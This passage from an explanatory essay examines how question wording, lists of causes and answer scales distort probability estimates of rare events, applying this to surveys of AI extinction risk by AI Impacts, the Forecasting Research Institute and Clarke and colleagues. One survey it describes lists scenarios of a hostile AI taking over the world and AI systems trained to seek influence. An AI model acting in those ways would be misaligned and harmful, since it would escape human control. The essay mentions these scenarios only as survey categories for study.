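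Idson and colleagues asked people to rate the evidence for and against various statements, then used the ratings to predict the probabilities people gave those statements. The revised equation predicted them more accurately than the original. But a more flexible equation can often fit answers better even if its explanation is wrong, so the totals are stronger evidence against the original equation than the improved fit is.

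Support theory also assumes that a hypothesis has the same support whichever hypothesis it is compared with. This assumption implies the product rule for multiplying odds, which the missing parcel example illustrated. *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments* (2012) tested the rule by asking people how likely a cyclist was to win a simulated race. Their answers systematically violated the rule. When two competitors were similar in one respect, people gave more weight to their differences in other respects.

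Suppose Anna and Beth climb equally well, but Anna sprints slightly better. Someone comparing them may ignore climbing and decide that Anna's sprint gives her a large advantage. If Anna instead races Carla, who differs from her in both skills, the same sprint may seem less important. No single support value for Anna fits both comparisons. A scenario's judged probability may likewise depend on how closely it resembles the alternative given in the question.

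### Random error and small samples

Martin Hilbert argued in 2012 that noise in the mental channels that carry information could produce various biases. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts developed a similar idea in *Surprisingly Rational*, the account of random errors in memory described earlier. In their model, a person who recalls a case has the same small chance, d, of wrongly counting it or wrongly leaving it out. The average estimate of an event with probability P is then:

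P + d − 2dP

Memory errors can inflate estimates of rare events. Suppose an airline employee remembers 1,000 flights, of which 20 landed at the wrong airport, and misremembers each flight with a probability of 5%. On average, the employee will correctly count 19 of the 20 diverted flights but also wrongly count 49 of the other 980, giving an estimate of 68 instead of 20. Estimates for each cause of diversion are inflated in the same way.

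| Event | True number | Correctly counted | Wrongly counted | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diversion | 20 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 68.0 |
| Diversion because of fog | 8 | 7.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 |
| Diversion because of illness on board | 6 | 5.7 | 49.7 | 55.4 |
| Diversion because of a technical fault | 4 | 3.8 | 49.8 | 53.6 |
| Diversion for another reason | 2 | 1.9 | 49.9 | 51.8 |

The estimates for the four causes add up to 218 flights, or 21.8%, compared with 6.8% for diversions as a whole. The gap of 15 percentage points is three times the error rate, because the employee makes four estimates instead of one. In general, the total for n parts exceeds the estimate for the whole by (n − 1) × d, where d is the error rate. The gap does not depend on what the causes are or on the employee's ability to think of them.

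Costello and Watts also looked for combinations of answers in which the errors should cancel. For example, the probability of rain plus the probability of wind, minus the probability of both, minus the probability of at least one, must equal zero. Each of the four estimates contains an error, but two of the errors are added and two are subtracted. In two experiments, such combinations averaged very close to zero, even though people's individual answers were biased. Costello and Watts argue that there would be no reason to expect such a precise result if people judged by rules of thumb.

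Errors would cancel in the same way under the formula given earlier for *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which adds imaginary cases for and against an event. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) propose that people make this adjustment because they can recall only a few cases. Someone who recalls five ferry crossings, all on time, would be unwise to conclude that ferries are never late. Adding two imaginary crossings, one late and one on time, puts the chance of a late crossing at 1/7, or 14%, which is often more sensible than zero. Zhu and colleagues argue that the adjustment makes individual estimates more accurate, but the estimates for an event's parts no longer sum to the estimate for the whole.

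A person with 18 cases in mind, plus one imaginary case on each side, would give the same average answers as the airline employee with a 5% error rate. We therefore can't tell from the averages whether people misremember cases or correct for having too few of them.

Both accounts differ from support theory in what they predict when the evidence changes. In the study with five murder suspects, the noise model gives a total of 100% + 3d for both versions of the story. The model can explain the higher total in the second version only if people made more errors on that version, whereas support theorists attribute the rise to the stronger evidence.

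Random error and independent sampling don't explain Macchi and colleagues' totals below 100%, because the errors on two opposite outcomes cancel. They also can't explain why horses and tarantulas affect a single answer differently. A sampling theory can explain that difference only if it allows one thought to influence the next.

### Where people start thinking

*Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people think of possibilities in a chain, each tending to lead to a related one, and that the examples in a question determine where the chain begins. To test this, the researchers asked 84 people to imagine a photograph containing a particular object, such as a table, and to estimate the probability that the photograph also contained an object beginning with C. Some read "a chair, a curtain, or any other object beginning with C". Others read the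 same question with "a cow, a canoe" as the examples, or with no examples.

The typical examples raised the estimates and the untypical ones lowered them. In the chain model, someone who is thinking of objects in a room with a table and starts with a chair is already at a likely answer and tends to stay near it. Someone who starts with a canoe quickly moves on to other things, many of which don't begin with C. The estimate is the share of these thoughts that fit the question, so starting with a canoe lowers it. The effect should fade as people think for longer, because the starting point matters less.

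The rise with typical examples seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which naming tarantulas or large European countries had almost no effect. The categories may explain the difference. People can easily think of a typical European country, but objects beginning with C are harder to think of, and participants had only 20 seconds. Mentioning a chair may therefore have been a useful reminder, even though it was a typical answer.

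After the question about C, everyone estimated the probability of an object beginning with C or R, with no examples given. People who had just read the untypical examples, such as cows and canoes, gave lower estimates than those who had read no examples. Typical examples had no reliable effect on this second estimate.

### A list of far-fetched catastrophes

These findings make it hard to predict how a list of catastrophes would affect an estimate without knowing how the questioner uses the list. Suppose a panel judges the probability that a disaster will kill at least a tenth of humanity this century. Given only that description, most members would probably think of nuclear war and pandemics. If the question adds "because of a supervolcano, a nearby exploding star or any other cause", they may spend less time on the likelier causes and give a lower answer, even though the question now names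 two ways the disaster could happen.

The same scenarios would probably raise the total if each had its own question. With 20 separate questions and an error rate of only 0.5%, the sum under the noise model is 9.5 percentage points higher than the answer to a single question. An analyst could therefore get a low figure by putting the far-fetched scenarios in one question, or a high one by asking about them one at a time.

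When a single question lists an event's possible causes, experts who have already considered the likely ones learn little from the list, so its complexity may lower their estimates. People who know less may raise theirs if the list includes a serious danger they had overlooked. When each cause gets its own question, experts should be less likely to give an inflated total if they can draw on more cases, but nobody has many global catastrophes to recall.

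Listing far-fetched alternatives to the disaster could have the opposite effect from listing far-fetched causes. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2016), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, use their chain model to explain the "dud alternative effect", in which weak alternatives make an event seem more likely. But Eva and Brooks describe a study in which even implausible alternative diagnoses lowered students' ratings of the main diagnosis. The results may differ because those students rated every diagnosis on the list, which made each implausible one a separate category.

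The experiments don't show how large the effect would be for a catastrophe. In Sarah's case, the untypical example lowered the average from 56.2% to 44.6%, a fall of about 12 percentage points. An estimate of 1% can't fall that far, but multiplying its odds by about 0.63, as the example did in Sarah's case, would reduce it to roughly 0.6%. A questionnaire that began with exploding stars might also lower the answers to a later, more general question, as the cows and canoes did.

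## How large can the distortion be when the true probability is below one percent?

The pull towards equal shares could make a rare event seem twice as likely as it is if the log-odds formula describes the pull better, or fifty times as likely if the linear formula does. The log-odds formula multiplies a small probability by a modest factor, while the linear formula adds a nearly fixed amount to it.

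### The same risk in both formulas

Suppose a hospital has a 0.1% chance of losing all its electricity this year. Its engineer knows the equipment and would answer 0.1% from the evidence alone, but w, the strength of the pull on the engineer's answer, is 0.1. This is fairly weak compared with the w of at least 0.25 implied by the answers from members of the Decision Analysis Society.

If the hospital's manager asks a single yes-or-no question, the equal share is 50%. The linear formula gives:

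0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 5% + 0.09% = 5.09%

For the log-odds formula, a probability of 0.1% has odds of 0.001/0.999, or 0.001001, and the equal share of 50% has odds of 1:

odds = 1^0.1 × 0.001001^0.9 = 0.001997

P = 0.001997/1.001997 = 0.20%

The engineer's answer is therefore about 51 times the true probability under one formula and twice the true probability under the other.

Now suppose the power could fail in nine equally likely ways that exclude one another, such as a storm, a fire or a flood. Each has a probability of 0.1%/9, or 0.0111%. The manager asks a separate yes-or-no question about each and adds up the answers. With the linear formula, the steps are:

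0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.0111% = 5.01% for each cause

9 × 5.01% = 45.1% in total

With the log-odds formula, they are:

odds = 1^0.1 × 0.0001111^0.9 = 0.000276, or a probability of 0.0276% for each cause

9 × 0.0276% = 0.25% in total

Almost all of the 45% comes from adding 5% nine times, so it has little to do with the hospital. With eighteen causes, the linear total would be 90%, but the log-odds total would rise only to 0.27%. Under the log-odds formula, splitting a low-probability event into m equal parts multiplies the total by about m^w. If w is 0.1, even a thousand parts would only double the total.

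The linear total also depends on whether the answers must add up to 100%. If the engineer divides 100% among the nine causes and "no power failure", equal shares would give the nine causes a combined 90%. The linear formula then gives 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 9.1% instead of 45%. The log-odds formula still gives 0.25%.

### Why ordinary experiments can't choose between them

The two formulas give similar results for the probabilities that most experimenters study. The table shows the answer to a single yes-or-no question when w is 0.1.

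| Probability from the evidence alone | Linear formula | Log-odds formula |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| 30% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 12.2% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.20% |
| 0.001% | 5.0% | 0.003% |

At 30%, the formulas differ by 0.2 percentage points. When Ding and Feldman asked how likely it was that Sunday would not be the hottest day of the week, individual answers had a standard deviation of about 23 points. With that much variation, a researcher would need more than 100,000 participants to detect a 0.2-point difference reliably, even if they already knew w and what the evidence suggested. At 0.1%, one prediction is about 25 times the other, so a small experiment could distinguish between the formulas.

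The linear formula describes individuals poorly. If everyone had a w of 0.1, nobody could answer a yes-or-no question with less than 5%, and some people plainly do. The formula may still describe averages, since a minority who answer 50% can produce the same average as a small shift toward 50% by everyone. If 10% of people answer 50% and the other 90% answer 0.1%, the average is 5.09%, as the linear formula gives, but the median is 0.1%. If the same people answered nine questions about the separate causes, the averages would add up to 45% and the medians to 0.1%. Using medians therefore reduces this kind of error considerably, provided that the people who answer 50% are a minority.

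### The little evidence near or below one percent

Very few of the experiments on lists and categories involve probabilities near 1%. The lowest equal share in Ding and Feldman's replication was the 1/30 in the stock question, which showed no reliable effect. The opposite question, how likely it was that IBM's shares would not rise the most, showed none either. Both groups gave a median of 90%, although the equal shares were 50% and 97%.

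Horse races provide data below 1%. Long shots at 100 to 1 seem to win about 0.4% of the time, although their odds imply about 1%. In a race with ten runners and a w of 0.1, the linear formula would turn 0.4% into 1.4%, and the log-odds formula would turn it into 0.6%. The 1% implied by the odds lies between these figures and partly reflects the track's cut, so it doesn't favour either formula. This suggests that errors can stay within a factor of two or three when people compare rare outcomes side by side and see thousands of results, which people judging a one-off disaster can't do.

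Researchers can compare people's estimates of how often different causes of death occur with official statistics, and many causes account for far less than 1% of deaths. Slovic and colleagues found that people generally overestimated rare causes, and that they exaggerated some causes more than others that were equally common. The researchers attributed this difference partly to how easily people could remember or imagine each cause. Telling participants to avoid these errors did not help. But these experiments did not test whether splitting one cause into parts changes its estimate.

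Answering this question requires an experiment in which people estimate the probability of an event under two different descriptions, and the event's true probability is known to be below 1%. Such experiments are hard to find, though mortality statistics would make one fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask one group how many of every million deaths result from contact with animals, and ask other groups about dogs, snakes, bees and all other animals separately.

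### Insurance against terrorism

Some of the most direct evidence on rare events comes from what people would pay for insurance. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that consumers making hypothetical choices would pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered a crash for any reason. The second policy pays out in every case that the first one does, so it must be worth at least as much. Johnson and colleagues also give examples that suggest people make similar mistakes in real insurance markets.

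The usual finding is that the parts add up to more than the whole, but here a single part exceeded it. Support theory allows this. If "a crash for any reason" has a support of 2, "a crash caused by terrorism" has 3 and "a crash for another reason" has 1, the whole still has less support than the 4 of its parts combined, as the theory requires. The pull towards equal shares can't explain the result on its own. For both policies the question is yes-or-no, so the equal share is 50% and the less likely event should still get the lower answer. The word "terrorism" probably brings to mind a frightening scene that "any reason" does not.

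However, the price people offer for insurance doesn't directly measure how likely they think the event is. Suppose a policy pays $100,000 and the chance of dying in a terrorist attack on the flight is 1 in 10 million. The policy is worth one cent on average. A traveller who offers $5 is offering 500 times that, which would match the average payout if the chance were 1 in 20,000. But the traveller may not believe the chance is that high. They may want relief from a particular fear, or may simply think of $5 as a small amount.

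Even people who know the exact probability can react to it in unexpected ways. *Rediscovering Risk* warns that, when it comes to how strongly probabilities affect consumers' choices, "near zero and one, all bets are off". People who pay more to insure against terrorism could therefore be misjudging its probability, giving their estimate too much weight, or both.

*Sacrificing Civil Liberties*, a study of attitudes to passenger screening after the attacks of September 11, 2001, reports that people's estimates of terrorism risk varied widely. It also reports that "embeddedness effects", in which people respond to part of a risk much as they would to the whole, were especially clear for terrorism. David Mandel reported in 2005 that people judged the risk of a terrorist attack to be higher when he divided attacks into different kinds. His study is closer to an unpacking experiment on a rare disaster,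 but nobody knows the true probability of an attack, and an attack somewhere in a large country may not be rare.

### Rounding and the smallest answer

The size of the distortion also depends on which numbers people are willing to write down. Many people answer in whole percentages, so someone who thinks a risk is 0.1% must write either 0% or 1%. This is a milder version of the problem caused by the 5% steps in the experiment on students' majors.

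Rounding matters more when an analyst adds up several answers. Suppose a person thinks nine dangers each have a probability of 0.1%, for a total of 0.9%. If they never write anything below 1%, the total becomes 9%, and if they round each answer to the nearest whole percent, it becomes zero. Rounding to the nearest percent can also turn a small change in belief into a large change in the total, which would be 0% for nine risks of 0.4% but 9% for nine risks of 0.6%.

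A reluctance to give answers below 1% can look like a pull towards equal shares. For a very unlikely event, a linear pull with a w of 0.02 and rounding up to 1% each add about one percentage point to the answer to each yes-or-no question. An analyst who sees only the total can't tell which happened. A finer scale would fix the rounding but might leave the pull unchanged.

Some people make the opposite error and treat a rare event as impossible. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes laboratory experiments on insurance and warranties in which many people offered nothing for cover, apparently because they thought the chance of a loss was too small to worry about. It also cites a study of risky business decisions in which only 22% of participants asked about probabilities. When another group received exact probabilities, fewer than 20% of them used the word "probability" while thinking aloud.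 Many people may therefore have no precise belief about a rare event until someone asks for a number, and may then choose between 0% and 1% on the spot.

When answers cluster at 0% and 1%, the average and the median can be far apart. Suppose 100 people all think a risk is 0.1%, but 80 write 0% and 20 write 1%. The average is 0.2% and the median is zero. If this happens for nine risks, the averages add up to 1.8% and the medians add up to zero. Using the median keeps a few answers of 50% from inflating the estimate, but it can also produce an estimate of zero for a real risk when most people round down.

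People can also struggle to interpret a small probability that someone else gives them. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) note that people find it hard to know how worried to be about a 1 in 100,000 chance of death unless they can compare it with something. That is a reason to give them familiar examples of rare events, but the examples can change their answers enormously.

### Five percent or one in fifteen million

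The most striking evidence comes from a survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, superforecasters and experts on global dangers estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, disease and AI, and tried to persuade one another. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates from the general public.

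When the graduates answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of events with known or estimated probabilities. The examples included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the missing number in "a 1-in-X chance".

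| Event by 2100 | Median answer in percent | Same answer as 1 in X | Median answer with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The drop is a scale effect, meaning it comes from how people express their answers. It is not an unpacking effect, because the follow-up didn't list ways for humanity to die out. It isn't partition dependence either, since both questions divided the future into extinction and survival.

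Neither formula can explain the drop with a constant w. In the linear formula, the answer to a yes-or-no question can't be lower than half of w, so an answer of 1 in 15 million requires a w of no more than 1 in 7.5 million. The log-odds formula can produce both answers only if w changes greatly. If people believed the chance was 1 in 15 million, w would have to be 0.82 when they answered in percentages and zero when they answered as 1 in X. It seems more likely that many people had no firm figure in mind and chose an answer that looked reasonable on whichever scale they saw. On a percentage scale 1% looks very small, but even 1 in 1,000 looks large on a scale that includes lightning deaths and future presidents.

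Other answers from the same public sample suggest that people often used 1% as a convenient small number. The graduates' median probability of extinction through nuclear war was 1% by 2030 and also 1% by 2050, although the second period is more than three times as long. But their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.001%, so some were evidently willing to use very small percentages when an event seemed remote enough.

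The follow-up changed both the answer format and the accompanying examples. The median for extinction is close to the figure for a newborn becoming president, so people may have used that example as a starting point. Or they may have made a sensible comparison and decided that extinction was a little less likely. To separate the two changes, researchers could give one group the lightning and presidency examples in percentages, and ask another to answer as 1 in X after seeing only common events, such as a die roll.

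The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. If the yearly risk were constant, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100 would mean humanity would be expected to survive for more than a billion years, longer than animals have existed. Humans may be harder to wipe out than other species, but that much confidence is difficult to justify. This reasoning doesn't rule out 5%, because nuclear weapons and other modern dangers are too new for humanity's long survival to be good evidence about them.

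An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting personally, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's own participants. Most of the experts already had views on these risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. These are good reasons to expect a smaller effect, but they don't show how much smaller. Even a format change with far less effect than the one in the public survey, such as a 1,000-fold reduction, would lower an estimate of 1% to 0.001%.

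### The plan to test better questions

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced its founding, it named low-probability events as one of the gaps in the science of forecasting. After the tournament, it proposed a project to find and test better ways of asking about them. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the post that set out this plan, describes a "Heisenberg effect", in which people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too high a probability when asked about them. The name refers to the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the idea that measuring something can disturb it.

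If this is right, a list of separate questions may be especially harmful for rare events. Someone who had never thought about nine remote dangers would treat them all as impossible until asked about them. Each question would then turn a zero into a small positive number, and the total would depend heavily on the number of questions.

The institute also considered what to do if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, which is a thousand times smaller. It suggested treating the lower forecast of a catastrophe as if it were the higher one, to be safe. But people rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001% (1 in 100 million), so someone who ought to give that figure may well write 0.001% instead. Fewer people are likely to make the opposite mistake. In that case, raising the lowest forecasts would add to an existing overestimate.

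### How the scale and the list can combine

The scale and the list can each inflate an estimate, and their effects can multiply. Suppose a person who can use any number puts the chance of some disaster at 1 in 100,000. Asked separately about nine ways it could happen, they think harder about each and put each at 1 in 300,000, which adds up to 3 in 100,000. If the questionnaire asks for percentages instead, and the person never writes less than 1%, the single estimate becomes at least 1% and the nine add up to at least 9%.

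| Scale | One question about the disaster | Nine separate questions, added up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in X | 0.001% | 0.003% |
| Percentages, with nothing below 1% | 1% | 9% |

The list triples the estimate on the first scale and multiplies it by nine on the percentage scale. The 9% in the last cell is 9,000 times the 0.001% in the first, with a factor of 1,000 coming from the percentage scale and a factor of nine from asking about each scenario separately. The person's beliefs about the nine scenarios hardly affect the total on the percentage scale, because any belief below 1% gives the same answer.

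*Medicine in words and numbers* reports an experiment that varied both the list and the scale, though for medical diagnoses rather than rare disasters. Participants judged the probabilities of possible diagnoses in three cases, using a scale with words, numbers or both. Some saw a short list that ended in a general category for other diagnoses, while others saw a longer list that split this category into parts. The probabilities added up to more than 100% on all three scales, and the excess was greater with the long list, so changing from numbers to words did not remove the effect of the list. The experiment did not test a scale designed for very small probabilities. A 1-in-X format might remove the 1% minimum but leave people just as sensitive to the number of scenarios.

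## Do surveys of AI catastrophe risk show these effects?

Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters include several sets of questions whose answers should be consistent with each other, such as the probability of a catastrophe and the probability of one of its causes. Some of the answers are inconsistent in ways that resemble the experimental results. This evidence is weak, though, because nobody seems to have given randomly chosen groups of experts different breakdowns of the same AI catastrophe. Most of the estimates also date from 2020 to 2023, so they show how people answered the questions then but are little evidence of the risk today.

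### Naming loss of control

The most useful comparison begins with AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 responded. It asked some respondents for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. It asked others the same question with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and nobody answered both.

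Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated both questions in October 2023. They had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, and the response rate was 15%. They also gave a third random group the broad question with a 100-year limit.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Year | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
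| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The second question describes a narrower event than the first, because losing control of advanced AI is only one way that AI advances could destroy humanity. Yet its median answer was twice as high in both years. AI Impacts suggested that the 2022 result could be noise, or could come from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture.

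The medians exaggerate the difference between versions of the question. Most people answer in round numbers, and Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, noted that the middle of the range lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents answered 10% or more, depending on the version. The highest share must have come from the question about loss of control, since only that version had a median of 10%. The share for any version with a median of 5% was therefore at most 10.2 percentage points lower.

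The means differ by less, but the differences are harder to attribute to chance. Based on the published standard deviations, a difference as large as the one in 2022 would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and one as large as the one in 2023, when the groups were larger, less than 1% of the time. Naming loss of control probably raised the answers by a factor of about 1.2 on average.

This result resembles the one for terrorism insurance, and again support theory can explain it but a pull towards equal shares can't. The phrase "inability to control" may bring to mind a convincing story that "AI advances" does not. But the result isn't strictly an unpacking effect, because the narrower question names only one cause.

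Some respondents may also have misread the question. When asked about "human inability to control" AI, they might have taken the inability for granted and estimated how likely it was to lead to extinction, much as some of the search planners may have done with the missing hunter. AI Impacts tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer, which should catch the worst confusions but perhaps not this one.

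The 100-year limit had little effect, lowering the mean by 1.8 percentage points and leaving the median at 5%. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

AI Impacts could test for an unpacking effect by asking one group about extinction caused by AI and another about extinction caused by "loss of control, deliberate misuse, war or any other effect of AI". A third group could give a separate probability for each cause. Researchers used this design for homicide, and the surveys have enough respondents for it.

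### One probability or five outcomes

Nearly all the respondents also estimated how "high-level machine intelligence" would affect humanity in the long run, assuming that it will exist. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five categories, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

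With five categories the equal share is 20%, so a pull towards it should produce lower answers than a yes-or-no question does. In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the broad yes-or-no question. We would expect the opposite from the wording, since "extremely bad" can include disasters short of extinction and the question takes the arrival of very capable AI for granted. If the evidence suggested the same probability for both questions, the linear formula gives:

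w = (16.2 − 9.0)/(50 − 20) = 0.24

But the same calculation for 2022, when the means were 15.7% and 14%, gives a w of only 0.06. The median was 5% for both questions in both years, so whatever lowered the mean in 2023 mostly affected people who gave high answers. The five categories may also have reminded them of the good outcomes, which a question about extinction doesn't mention.

The same people answered both questions, and AI Impacts has published the anonymised 2022 data, so a researcher could compare each person's two answers instead of the averages. This would show whether many people gave slightly lower answers with five categories or a few gave much lower ones. It couldn't separate the effect of the categories from the effect of the different wording.

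### Every task and every occupation

A much larger gap appears in forecasts of when AI will be able to do all human work. Grace and colleagues asked one random group when high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task, would be feasible. They asked another when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation.

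| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates are now outdated, but the gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys, which is too large and consistent to be noise.

The group asked about occupations had more to think about before it answered. It first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Each respondent then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, most often one in computing, mathematics or science. Full automation can't happen until the hardest occupation is automated, so thinking about hard cases should make the estimated date later, much as naming long, untypical steps raised people's estimates of how long a task would take.

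Grace and colleagues mention this explanation but don't commit to it, because the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work, or have estimated when companies would actually replace their workers, despite an instruction to consider only what was feasible. AI Impacts could test how much the examples matter by asking half of the respondents about all occupations before giving them the examples.

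### Dividing up a catastrophe that has already happened

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked specialists to divide a catastrophe into scenarios. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 responses. They told the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, and asked how likely each of these was to have been the cause:

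- a single AI system with hostile goals that quickly takes over the world
- many AI systems that developers have accidentally trained to seek influence
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals in place of what people care about
- a war that AI made worse
- deliberate misuse of AI
- any other scenario

An equal split across the six categories would give each one 16.7%. The means ranged from 15% to 25%. The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined 50%, the same as an equal split would.

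Individual answers were much less equal. Nearly two-thirds of the researchers gave at least three scenarios 10% or less, and at least one researcher gave each scenario 70% or more. A quarter of the answers for the single hostile system were 5% or lower. Under the linear formula, no answer can be below w/6, so w was at most 0.3 for the people who gave those answers.

The average answers can be close to equal shares simply because the researchers disagree. If the researchers formed six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario, the mean for every scenario would be 16.7% even though nobody gave equal shares. Their answers would then differ from the mean by about 28 percentage points on average. The actual average difference was between 9 and 18 points, so the researchers did not all give equal shares, and they did not form six such groups.

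Equal shares may also be a reasonable answer. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and someone with little evidence to separate the scenarios has no good reason to favour one. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were not always mutually exclusive. They also told respondents to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, so some respondents left categories blank.

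The survey used only one set of categories. Clarke and colleagues could have shown half of the researchers a version that combined the first three scenarios into one, "AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend". If the evidence suggests 50% for this group of scenarios and w is 0.3, the linear formula gives 50% with the original six categories. With four categories, the equal share falls to 25% and the formula gives 42.5%. If both halves of the researchers had given the same total for these scenarios, that would have been good evidence against partition dependence.

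Clarke and colleagues report that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the single hostile system since their first year in the field, and that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years. The lower estimates might reflect the growing list of categories, because a person who learns of four new scenarios has four more categories to assign probability to. But that person also has good reason to think the first scenario is less likely to be the cause.

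Unlike participants in the car experiments, the specialists did not neglect the last category, "Other". They gave it more than an equal share, and most of the scenarios they described in their comments had never appeared in print. The survey took the catastrophe as given, so its categories could have changed which scenarios seemed to deserve the most research, but not the estimated overall probability of a catastrophe.

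### Parts and totals in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters about separate causes of disaster and about the total. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100. Forecasters could revise their estimates until the end of October 2022. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

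| Cause, by 2100 | Extinction | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| Sum of the medians | 0.47% | 7.98% |
| Median for the total, asked separately | 1% | 9.05% |

When people estimate the probability of each part of an event separately, their estimates usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole event, as happened with Hill's search planners. But the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from any cause was about twice the sum of their estimates for the separate causes they were asked about.

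The list of causes isn't complete, so part of the gap may stand for dangers it doesn't name. The pathogen estimates also come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that discussing the subject could spread dangerous information. But the two figures could differ even if the list were complete and everyone had answered at the same time, because medians don't add up in the way that individual answers do. Here are three invented forecasters, each of whom is perfectly consistent:

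| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Bella | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Chen | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

The medians for the three causes add up to 0.3%, less than a tenth of the median total. If each forecaster instead worried about two dangers, giving 3% to each and 0.1% to the third, the medians could add up to 9%, while the median total would be 6.1%. Similarly, respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey had to make their answers for the five outcomes total 100%, but the medians added up to 60%.

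Means do add up if the same people answer every question. An even better check would be to compare each forecaster's total with the sum of their answers for the causes and for "anything else". Even this would test only consistency, because the forecasters could see both kinds of question and adjust one answer to fit the other, as the search planners may have done. We would still need separate groups to learn how a list changes the total.

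AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and 12% that it would cause a catastrophe. For all causes, the Forecasting Research Institute reports expert medians of 6% and 20%. Subtracting one set from the other gives only a rough comparison, because the experts also included specialists in other dangers and the two sets may reflect different people's answers.

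The superforecasters' low estimates are evidence against the kind of distortion the linear formula describes. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. Under that formula, at least half of them had a w of no more than 0.0002% on that question. A pull that multiplies the odds could still have distorted their estimates.

### Surveys since 2025

Newer surveys have changed the wording or the scale without testing different ways of splitting the event into parts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted AI Impacts' broad question for an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

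Most of that difference probably comes from who attended, since people worried about AI are more likely to go to such an event. AI had also advanced a great deal in more than two years. But the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and asked people to pick a range instead of writing a number. Ranges are categories too, and they may have drawn some answers towards the middle. Everybody saw the same ranges, so we can't tell from the survey whether this happened.

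AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but had not published the results by October 2025, when it released its *FAQ* on its methods. It keeps its questions almost identical from year to year, which makes changes in opinion easier to track. But any distortion from the original categories would carry over into each new survey.

### Do settled views protect experts?

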